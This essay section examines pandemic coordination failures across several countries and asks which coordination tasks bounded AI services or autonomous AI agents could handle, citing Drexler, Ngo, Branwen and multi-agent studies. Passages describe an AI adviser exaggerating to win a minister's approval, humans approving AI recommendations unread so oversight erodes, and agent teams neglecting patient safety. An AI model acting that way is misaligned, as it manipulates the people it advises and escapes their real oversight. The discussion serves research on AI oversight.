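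The same US government ran Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme that the Covid Crisis Group counts as a major success. Like Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, it had one measurable goal, plenty of money and leaders who could make decisions. The wider US response had many goals, and state governors controlled much of it.

The American reviews probably overstate what better organisation could have achieved. GAO examines how agencies are managed, so it mostly finds faults in management. Philip Zelikow, who directed the Covid Crisis Group, is a historian of government decision-making and had also directed the 9/11 Commission. Neither could easily measure how many deaths resulted from confusion and how many from disagreement. By 2021, a governor who banned mask mandates usually knew the federal advice and rejected it, so clearer roles would not have changed the decision.

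### Sweden's dissent

Sweden's Corona Commission reached a conclusion that fits poorly with New Zealand's. In its final report of February 2022, it endorsed the country's general choice of advice and voluntary measures over strict orders. But it also thought that Sweden should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020, that the government should have led the response from the start, and that ministers had relied too heavily on one body, the Public Health Agency.

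In the spring of 2020, Sweden had far more deaths per person than Norway or Finland. Yet by several estimates, its excess mortality over 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. Sweden's own commission judged the country's central leadership to be weak, but by these estimates Sweden did better than many countries with detailed national rules.

One explanation for Sweden's tolerable result is that Swedes cooperated without much direction. Many live alone, many could work from home, and trust in public institutions is high. If so, central coordination matters less where people already tend to act in compatible ways. Another explanation is that vaccines arrived before Sweden's early mistakes could cause more deaths. The Swedish case is a good reason to doubt that a clear chain of command is necessary for such a result, though it does not show that weak leadership is harmless.

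### The Panel's 28 countries

The Independent Panel's comparison of 28 countries included the seven that had done best, according to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021). The Panel found that responses were most effective where it was clear who had the authority to decide. Good coordination between levels of government also helped, as did timely scientific advice that leaders followed.

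The Panel's hindsight is also a problem for this apparent evidence that coordination was decisive. A chain of command that looks clear in a country that did well can look rigid in one that did badly. British ministers also followed scientific advice in early March 2020, when the advice was to wait.

Comparing only the best and worst performers can also turn up patterns by luck. Suppose that half of all countries have some feature that makes no difference. The chance that at least six of the seven best performers have it, and at most one of the seven worst, is only about 0.4%. But if researchers consider 50 such features, the chance that at least one shows this pattern is about 18% (1 − 0.996⁵⁰). The Panel had sensible reasons to focus on authority and advice, so its findings deserve more weight than the results of a random search, but they are still more useful as a hypothesis than as a test.

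### Preparedness scores

Before the pandemic, two systems scored countries for preparedness. In the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary process run with WHO, experts assess a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, an independent project, scores nearly every country from public information. In 2019 the index ranked the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th.

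The Panel found that such scores did not predict which countries would do well. It compared evaluation scores with age-adjusted recorded deaths per 100,000 people in the 50 days after each country's first death. It concluded that the scores did not account for political leadership, trust and the ability to adapt quickly.

Thomas Bollyky and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), covering 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They studied infection rates and the infection fatality ratio separately, adjusting for factors such as age that a government can't change during a pandemic. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either. Neither did democracy, income inequality, hospital capacity or universal health care, according to *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), a press release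 from IHME, the health research institute involved.

Trust did better. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. Bollyky and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every country had matched Denmark, which ranks higher than about three-quarters of countries on trust:

| Change in every country | Estimated reduction in global infections |
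|---|---|
| Danish level of trust in government | 12.9% (5.7% to 17.8%) |
| Danish level of trust in other people | 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%) |

The larger effect is for trust between citizens, which a government can influence only slowly. These reductions would also occur only if trust itself caused the difference in infections.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) took a more favourable view of preparedness in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They found that countries with higher GHS scores had lower excess mortality after adjusting for age, under-reporting and income. Several of them had helped produce the index and so had an interest in the result, but the problem they set out to correct was real.

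### Why the studies disagree

Unadjusted death counts make well-prepared countries look worse than they are, because rich countries tend to have higher preparedness scores, older populations and better death records. GHS Index's *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a WHO estimate that six out of seven infections in Africa went undetected.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 30% of people in each of two countries catch the virus, and it kills 5% of infected people aged 65 or over and 0.05% of infected younger people.

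| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 3% |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 | 312 | 60 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 90% | 25% |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 | 281 | 15 |

The older country records about 19 times as many deaths per person, although both controlled the virus equally well. To remove this distortion, Ledesma and colleagues calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

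ratio = excess deaths / Σ (*N*ₐ × *m*ₐ)

Here *N*ₐ is the number of people in age group *a*, and *m*ₐ is the COVID-19 death rate for that age group in a reference country. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had at the reference country's death rates. The ratio uses excess deaths instead of recorded COVID-19 deaths because excess deaths include people who died without being tested. If the older country is the reference, both countries in the example have a ratio of 1.

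This explains why Ledesma and colleagues disagree with simple comparisons of recorded deaths, but it explains less of their disagreement with Bollyky and colleagues, who also allowed for age and undetected infections. One remaining difference is the outcome each study measured. If preparedness cut infections by 15% and the fatality ratio by another 15%, deaths would fall by 28% (1 − 0.85²). A study of deaths might detect this combined effect even if each part was too small to distinguish from random variation.

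The studies also adjusted for different things. Ledesma and colleagues controlled for income but not for every other advantage that well-prepared countries tend to share, such as effective courts or low corruption. A high score may partly reflect a competent state. If so, building another laboratory would raise a country's score but bring less benefit than the correlation suggests.

The most serious problem is how excess deaths were estimated. Many poorer countries don't register most deaths, so researchers estimate them with models. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from IHME, whose model predicted missing figures partly from the quality of a country's health care. Countries with better health care also tend to have higher preparedness scores, so the model may have created some of the association between preparedness and excess deaths. When the team used estimates from WHO or *The Economist*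 instead, the association did not appear.

The evidence that preparedness scores predicted lower mortality is fragile. The evidence that preparedness was useless is also weak, because the scores measure what a country has, not whether its leaders use it. Capacity can be useful even if countries with high scores also had many deaths. The GHS Index itself says that capacity doesn't automatically protect people and that results depend on political will and public trust.

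### Islands, age and SARS

Correlations across countries can mislead even when the death counts are right. Suppose islands have 50 deaths per 100,000 people, other countries have 250, and trust makes no difference. If six out of ten high-trust countries are islands, they will average 130 deaths per 100,000. If only two out of ten low-trust countries are islands, they will average 210. The high-trust group will have 38% fewer deaths only because more of its countries are islands.

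Researchers can adjust for whether a country is an island, but the category is crude. New Zealand can close its border more easily than Britain, which depends on lorries from France. Baker and colleagues list New Zealand, Australia, Singapore, Taiwan and China as countries that used elimination or tried to keep the virus out altogether, and that reported low or negative excess mortality in the first two years. Four of the five are surrounded by water, but China is not, and the islands of Britain and Ireland did not eliminate the virus. Geography therefore helped but did not determine the result.

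Bollyky and colleagues found that age accounted for nearly half of the variation in the infection fatality ratio between countries. A similar share of that variation remained unexplained, as did most of the variation in infection rates, so a modest benefit from good coordination could easily go unnoticed.

Experience of SARS creates a different problem for measuring the effect of institutions. Taiwan, Singapore and Vietnam all had SARS cases in 2003. Their people may have been quicker to wear masks and more willing to accept quarantine as a result, which would have helped under any government. But these countries also responded to SARS by improving their laws, laboratories and chains of command. Researchers who ignore SARS may credit those institutions with the effects of public caution, but if they adjust for it, they may remove part of the institutions' real effect, because SARS prompted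 the improvements.

The large studies had data on trust, corruption and preparedness, but none measured coordination directly, for example by scoring how quickly a government settled disputes or revised a plan. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that poor coordination caused most of the delay.

Comparisons within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries, because its geography, age structure and history with SARS stay almost the same and so can't explain the differences. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce ran more smoothly than its early testing, and Operation Warp Speed ran more smoothly than the wider American response. New Zealand chose its first strategy faster than its second. These contrasts suggest that the same officials coordinate much better when they have one clear goal and somebody with the authority to settle disputes, although money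 and experience gained during the crisis also played a part.

### Classifying the delay

The American problems with roles and data were mostly failures of coordination, because agencies and states had much of the information and equipment they needed but had no settled way to combine them. The confusion over the flights from Wuhan was closer to a failure to decide, because the health secretary could have named one agency to take charge. The disputes between London, Cardiff and Manchester were also failures of coordination, since one government controlled the money and another had to live with the restrictions.

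New Zealand's slow exit from its elimination strategy was mainly a decision failure. The cabinet had the authority to review the strategy, and the country's institutions were working together well, but the Delta variant had made their plan much harder to sustain. If every institution agrees on a plan, nobody may be responsible for noticing that it has stopped working. Whether a bounded AI service could take on that job, or any of the other four, depends on how much of the work is analysis and how much requires authority.

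---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use the two UK inquiry pages (S1 and S11). According to the researcher's note, the original link was refused with an order not to look for it under another address, and nobody has confirmed that these pages are a different text. If you clear them, I can add much more about COBR, SAGE and the four governments to the British part. I also avoided the mirror copies of the New Zealand and Panel reports (S8 and S12). I had no pages for GAO, the Covid Crisis Group, Ledesma and colleagues or Sweden's commission. Those passages, and some dates and figures elsewhere in the section, come from general knowledge and need checking.

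## Which parts of coordination bounded AI services could take on

Coordinating an outbreak response means keeping track of many institutions for weeks while the facts change. Some writers on AI favour using bounded services to help with this, with people choosing among the results. Others expect the work to go to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over time, remember what has happened and act on their own.

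### The case for services

Drexler's 2019 report treats planning as an ordinary bounded task. An engineering plan uses limited money, materials and time to reach a limited goal, and designers can divide the work among several programs. One turns a client's wishes into a specification, another generates candidate designs, and others simulate and score them. None needs a goal that extends beyond the job.

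Advice looks harder to bound, because an adviser built to get results can do better by manipulating the client. Drexler would solve this by changing what developers optimise. Let *P* be the probability that a minister accepts a plan, and *V* the number of lives the plan saves if accepted. Suppose a plan would save 1,000 lives and has an even chance of acceptance. An AI adviser built to maximise *P* × *V* scores 500, and can raise its score to 900 by exaggerating enough to lift the chance of acceptance to 90%. An adviser built to maximise *V* alone scores 1,000 whether or not it exaggerates. Drexler warns that competition between developers could still favour advice that appeals to clients over advice that helps them.

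He would also have the adviser present several options and drop only those that are clearly worse than another. Suppose one plan leads to 2,000 deaths and 40 days of restrictions, a second to 3,000 deaths and 20 days, and a third to 3,500 deaths and 25 days. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so the adviser can discard it and leave ministers to choose between the other two.

Drexler accepts that people are too slow to make some decisions, such as launching a defensive missile. But he thinks this is rarely true of strategy, and a strategy that people approve slowly can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by making the choice themselves.

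In a later essay, *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, Drexler calls this kind of arrangement an "open agency". Some models propose plans, others criticise them, task-specific agents carry out the chosen steps within a budget and a schedule, and separate systems monitor the results. The same powerful model could fill several of these roles, because its limits come from the role it is given rather than from a lack of capability.

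### The case for agents

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do them all. His main objection is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. For example, as he wrote his critique, he relied on a general impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that impression and pass it to another that writes essays.

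An experienced outbreak coordinator has similar knowledge. She knows that one region's figures always arrive two days late and that a certain ministry's "next week" means next month. She may never have written this down, and she revises it constantly.

Ngo also asks who would manage the services. A program that assigns work to all the others needs a broad understanding of the world, and it may have to run for an arbitrarily long time to carry out and monitor a complex plan. That would make it much like the agent Drexler hopes to avoid. Ngo also expects pressure to remove people, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice adds little to a company. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

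Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, bases his argument more on speed and learning than on the length of the work. He compares agents with "tool AIs", which only supply information for people to act on. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act, and it can also gather the information it needs. In an outbreak, a tool might report that the evidence on airborne spread is weak, while an agent could order the experiment that would settle the question.

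Branwen's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI can speed up a share *a* of a process by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If half of a 30-day response is analysis and paperwork, and AI does that half 100 times as fast, the response still takes just over 15 days, nearly all of them spent waiting for people. As the tools improve, removing those people as well becomes more tempting.

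### Thirty days of an invented outbreak

Suppose doctors find a new respiratory virus near the border between two countries with different languages. For the next 30 days, 40 hospitals, two health ministries, two finance ministries and WHO have to act together. We can divide their coordination into seven tasks:

| Task | Can people check the output? | When does it end? | What does software lack? |
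|---|---|---|---|
| Merging situation reports | Yes, against the originals | With each day's report | Power to make hospitals report |
| Translating | Yes, with a second translator | With each document | Little, except for legal texts |
| Tracking promises | Yes, against deliveries | When someone keeps or cancels the promise | Power to enforce promises |
| Drafting options | Partly, because forecasts take time to test | With each decision | The right to set the aims |
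| Finding points of agreement | Yes, by asking the parties | When the parties vote | The parties' trust |
| Committing resources | Yes | On delivery | Legal authority |
| Taking responsibility | No | Not within the 30 days | Authority and trust |

Merging reports is the easiest task to hand over to an AI service. If hospitals report 212 patients but nine appear twice because they moved between hospitals, the service should publish a total of 203 and list the nine pairs of records, which an official can check in a few minutes. Translation is also easy to hand over, although a lawyer should read a contract in both languages before anybody signs it.

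A bounded AI service can track promises for a month as the facts change, without needing an agent, if a shared list records who promised what, to whom, and by when. Each morning, the service reads the list and the latest delivery records, reports what is overdue, and stops. If a ministry promised 20,000 test kits by day 12 and has sent only 8,000, everyone learns this on day 12. The service can't make the ministry send the rest, but governments find it easier to sustain cooperation when they notice broken promises quickly.

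A service could also check the assumptions behind the overall plan. The health ministries would write these down, for example that tracers reach most contacts within two days, and the service would test them against each day's figures. This might have prompted New Zealand's cabinet to review its elimination strategy sooner, though the cabinet could have ignored the prompt.

A written list loses some of the knowledge Ngo has in mind. Officials could write down that a partner ministry is unreliable, but few would want to circulate the document. People would probably have to keep doing the work that depends on such knowledge, or give an AI service access to much more of their private correspondence than they would like.

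When an AI service drafts options, an official can check the arithmetic and sources immediately but may not find out for weeks whether a forecast was right. A second service could look for errors and omissions, as Drexler proposes. This would catch many mistakes, but it would not help much if both services relied on the same bad data.

Committing resources has a clear output and end, but it requires someone with the right to spend the money. The two finance ministers could sign a rule in advance that releases $20 million to the border region once laboratories confirm 50 cases. A program could then check the count and send the payment within minutes, carrying out a commitment that the ministers had taken time to approve.

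Taking responsibility differs from the other tasks because it has no finished product. Someone has to deal with problems that nobody assigned, explain decisions in public, and answer for them at an inquiry years later. Voters can remove a minister and a court can punish an official, but neither can sanction a program in a comparable way.

Services could therefore do most of the work in the first five tasks, but this is a poor guide to how much time they would save, because most of the 30 days before the PHEIC declaration were spent waiting for people with the authority to act.

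### Can AI help people agree?

Finding points of agreement is the most doubtful of the first five tasks, and researchers have tested it directly. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Participants each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the program combines these rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

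Across 5,734 participants, just over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The AI took seconds to produce them, while human mediators needed several minutes.

Groups were less divided afterwards. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the system, the first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities too much weight. In a dispute between governments, the side with fewer members might welcome this, but the larger side might reject the process.

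The experiment's conditions were still far from those of a pandemic. The groups had at most five members, who had no power over the policy and would not have to carry it out. They never spoke to one another directly. A later version of the essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), acknowledges that this kind of mediation may not build the trust people need to carry out an agreement.

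The same essay proposes a way to involve far more people. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. This would produce 111 statements, each drawn from only ten inputs, so participants could check any step. The essay presents this approach as still needing testing. *Habermolt* (2026), which discusses the same line of research, notes that people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. Health officials have very little time for that in the first month of an outbreak.

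A response does not always need more agreement. Critics of the Habermas Machine argue that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In early March 2020, British ministers and their senior scientists largely agreed to wait. An AI mediator that produced a statement everyone could support might have made this worse by obscuring the few objections.

### Pooling facts and settling differences

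AI seems to help more when people share an aim and differ only in the facts they have. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to discuss three job candidates by text chat and choose the best one. Each member saw some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could reliably find the best one only by combining what its members knew.

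In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and raised an alternative when people agreed too quickly. It wasn't told which candidate was best. Groups chose the best candidate 15 times out of 46 (33%) without the model and 52 times out of 92 (57%) with it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each person privately.

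In late December 2019, a sequencing company, Wuhan's doctors and the city's health commission also each had some of the facts. A facilitator that asked each of them what they knew might have brought those facts together sooner. But even with help, more than four in ten groups in the experiment failed. Their members earned a bonus if they all chose correctly, whereas officials in Wuhan had reasons to keep quiet.

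People who want different things are harder to help. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide a real donation of $7,200 among charities. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donation, which gave participants a reason to compromise. AI facilitation still did not significantly increase agreement, although participants preferred to have it.

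The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, which would be $5.5 million of a $100 million emergency fund. This finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. Participants said they felt more included, but measures of who spoke showed no improvement. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a mediating service is fair, and governments would need to compare the service's effects on allocations with those of other mediators.

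The two studies used different models and tasks, so whether a task had a right answer may not fully explain their different results. It is still a plausible explanation, because people can learn a missing fact from a summary but not how much to value one charity over another.

A negotiation experiment suggests a safer way to use AI when interests differ. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs reached a deal, an AI go-between interviewed each side in confidence and proposed an improved version, which replaced the first deal only if both sides accepted it. These participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had to keep their first deal.

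Some of that satisfaction may have come from the interview itself. But one advantage of the design is that a bad proposal leaves both sides where they were. In October 2020, ministers and Greater Manchester's leaders were £5 million apart. A confidential go-between might have found that one side cared more about the total and the other about how soon the money arrived. It could not have helped if ministers mainly wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other cities.

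### What happens when AI agents work in teams

If governments used many services at once, the services would also have to coordinate with one another. Two recent studies found that teams of AI agents can fail in some of the ways human institutions do.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to trade for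 savings.

A single agent usually chose a safer balance than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. With a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

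Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across all five models from 24 points to four, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The explanation fits the news task less well.

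The most reliable remedy was to combine a written statement of the safety requirements with a named safety lead who had permission to change any part of the program. The lead alone also worked much better than most of the obvious remedies, which were unreliable. On the sepsis task, neither having agents review each other's work nor telling each agent it was personally responsible for safety closed the gap.

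All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. The study also uses the single agent's choice as the target, although reasonable doctors could prefer another balance between missed cases and cost. The comparison with human institutions is still striking, because in early 2020 American agencies that shared responsibility for the passengers from Wuhan had not agreed who was in charge.

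*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams whose agents served different people and drew on a shared resource. In one setting, researchers' agents competed overnight for a limited computing budget. In another, patients' agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic.

The coordinator generally did better than the team. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result in the computing task, compared with 30% for the team. As teams grew from four agents to 16, a smaller share of the agents did anything.

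At the clinic, some callers gave the facts about an urgent case in pieces over several calls. Opus 5's team handled 70% of these cases successfully, compared with 85% for the coordinator. In 80% of the cases where the patient missed the deadline, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, so missing information was usually not the cause. The agents often booked a later appointment rather than move a routine patient.

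When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. The coordinator, which didn't have these instructions, achieved 84%. In a third setting, agents placed group orders before reading their messages. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agents had read their messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran the attempts again.

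The single coordinator that beat many separate agents was close to a bounded service. It managed one night's computing budget or one morning's appointments, with fixed tools and a clear end. The experiment supports giving a shared task to one system, but it provides little evidence about whether that system should be a unified agent with open-ended goals. The coordinator also received everyone's requests and controlled the resource from the start, which real governments rarely allow anybody to do.

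Another problem with using the same model everywhere is that its copies may all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. With one model, Sol, groups finished an average of 6.00 jobs. Giving every agent in a group the same number reduced the average to 5.12, while giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.25. The different numbers apparently helped identical agents make different choices. If hundreds of hospitals bought masks through copies of one service, they might all turn to the same supplier unless the designers gave each copy a reason to choose differently.

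### Evidence from emergency planning and public health

The experiments above took place in chat rooms and simulated offices. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a project closer to real emergency work. Its researchers spent a year with a university's emergency preparedness team and developed a simulation over five rounds of design. Language-model agents played members of a crowd so the team could study how people move and share information when space or information is limited.

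Such a simulation could help with planning evacuations, and the long collaboration probably made it more relevant to the people who would use it. A national outbreak is much harder to simulate because it lasts for months, involves institutions that disagree, and depends on facts about the disease that nobody knows at first.

Public health agencies have more routine uses for AI. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* lists disease surveillance, countering misinformation and analysing public discussion among the possibilities, and mentions existing uses in health records and public health monitoring. Staff can check the output of most of these tasks. But a list of uses doesn't show whether AI helps agencies make better or faster decisions. To find out, an agency could run the same exercise with two similar teams, give AI services to only one, and measure how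 long each team takes to agree on a plan and how many promises it loses track of.

### Does a coordination problem call for an agent?

If poor coordination caused most of the delay in 2020, one might argue that the world needs a unified AI agent. On this view, coordination requires keeping track of goals and context for months, and people and separate services can't do this fast enough during an outbreak.

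The conclusion doesn't follow, because some people coordinated quickly in 2020 without such an agent, for example in South Korea's testing programme and the RECOVERY trial. In both cases, a few people kept the goal in mind and had the authority to act or could quickly get permission. Bounded services could have supported them with translations, drafts and lists of unkept promises.

A unified agent would also have faced many of the same obstacles as everyone else. Even a fast agent with a good memory would have needed China to share its patient records, the FDA to let hospitals use their own tests, and the Treasury to provide money for Wales.

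Present law gives people and institutions the power to make such decisions. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight in medical research. A parliament could change the law to give an AI agent some decision-making power at home. But it could not make a foreign government obey the agent, and many of the worst delays involved more than one country.

Branwen and Ngo could reply that authority often shifts without any change in the law. Officials who receive good recommendations every day may stop reading them. If a service sends a minister 200 recommendations a day and each takes three minutes to consider, reviewing them all would take ten hours, so the minister will approve most of them unread. The service would then be making those decisions, whatever its official role.

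This is a serious weakness in Drexler's position, because his safeguards depend on people making real choices. One remedy is to limit the number of choices. If ministers agree in advance on rules for the routine cases and the service sends them only the 20 most important, they need an hour a day. Someone would also have to check samples of the routine decisions and make sure the service isn't treating important questions as routine.

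An agent might still be the better choice inside one organisation that has already delegated the authority, particularly when there are many small decisions to make at night, such as how to move swabs and chemicals between a country's laboratories. The organisation's managers could keep much of the safety of a bounded service by giving the agent a fixed budget and a mandate that expires every week. Each renewal would have to involve a real review, or the agent would soon be permanent in practice.

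Bounded services are not enough on their own. Drexler acknowledges that protecting the world from dangerous AI agents may require human coordination that is hard to achieve, and the same is true of protecting it from a virus. Services can make it easier to reach an agreement and to see who is breaking it, but they can't make a government want to share vaccines.

The work that Imperial's exhausted modellers and WHO's overloaded analysts couldn't keep up with was mostly reading, sorting and calculating, which bounded AI services can do. The case for a unified agent would be stronger if people in 2020 had agreed on their aims, had the authority to act, and still lost weeks because nobody could keep up with the details. These two groups come closest to that description.
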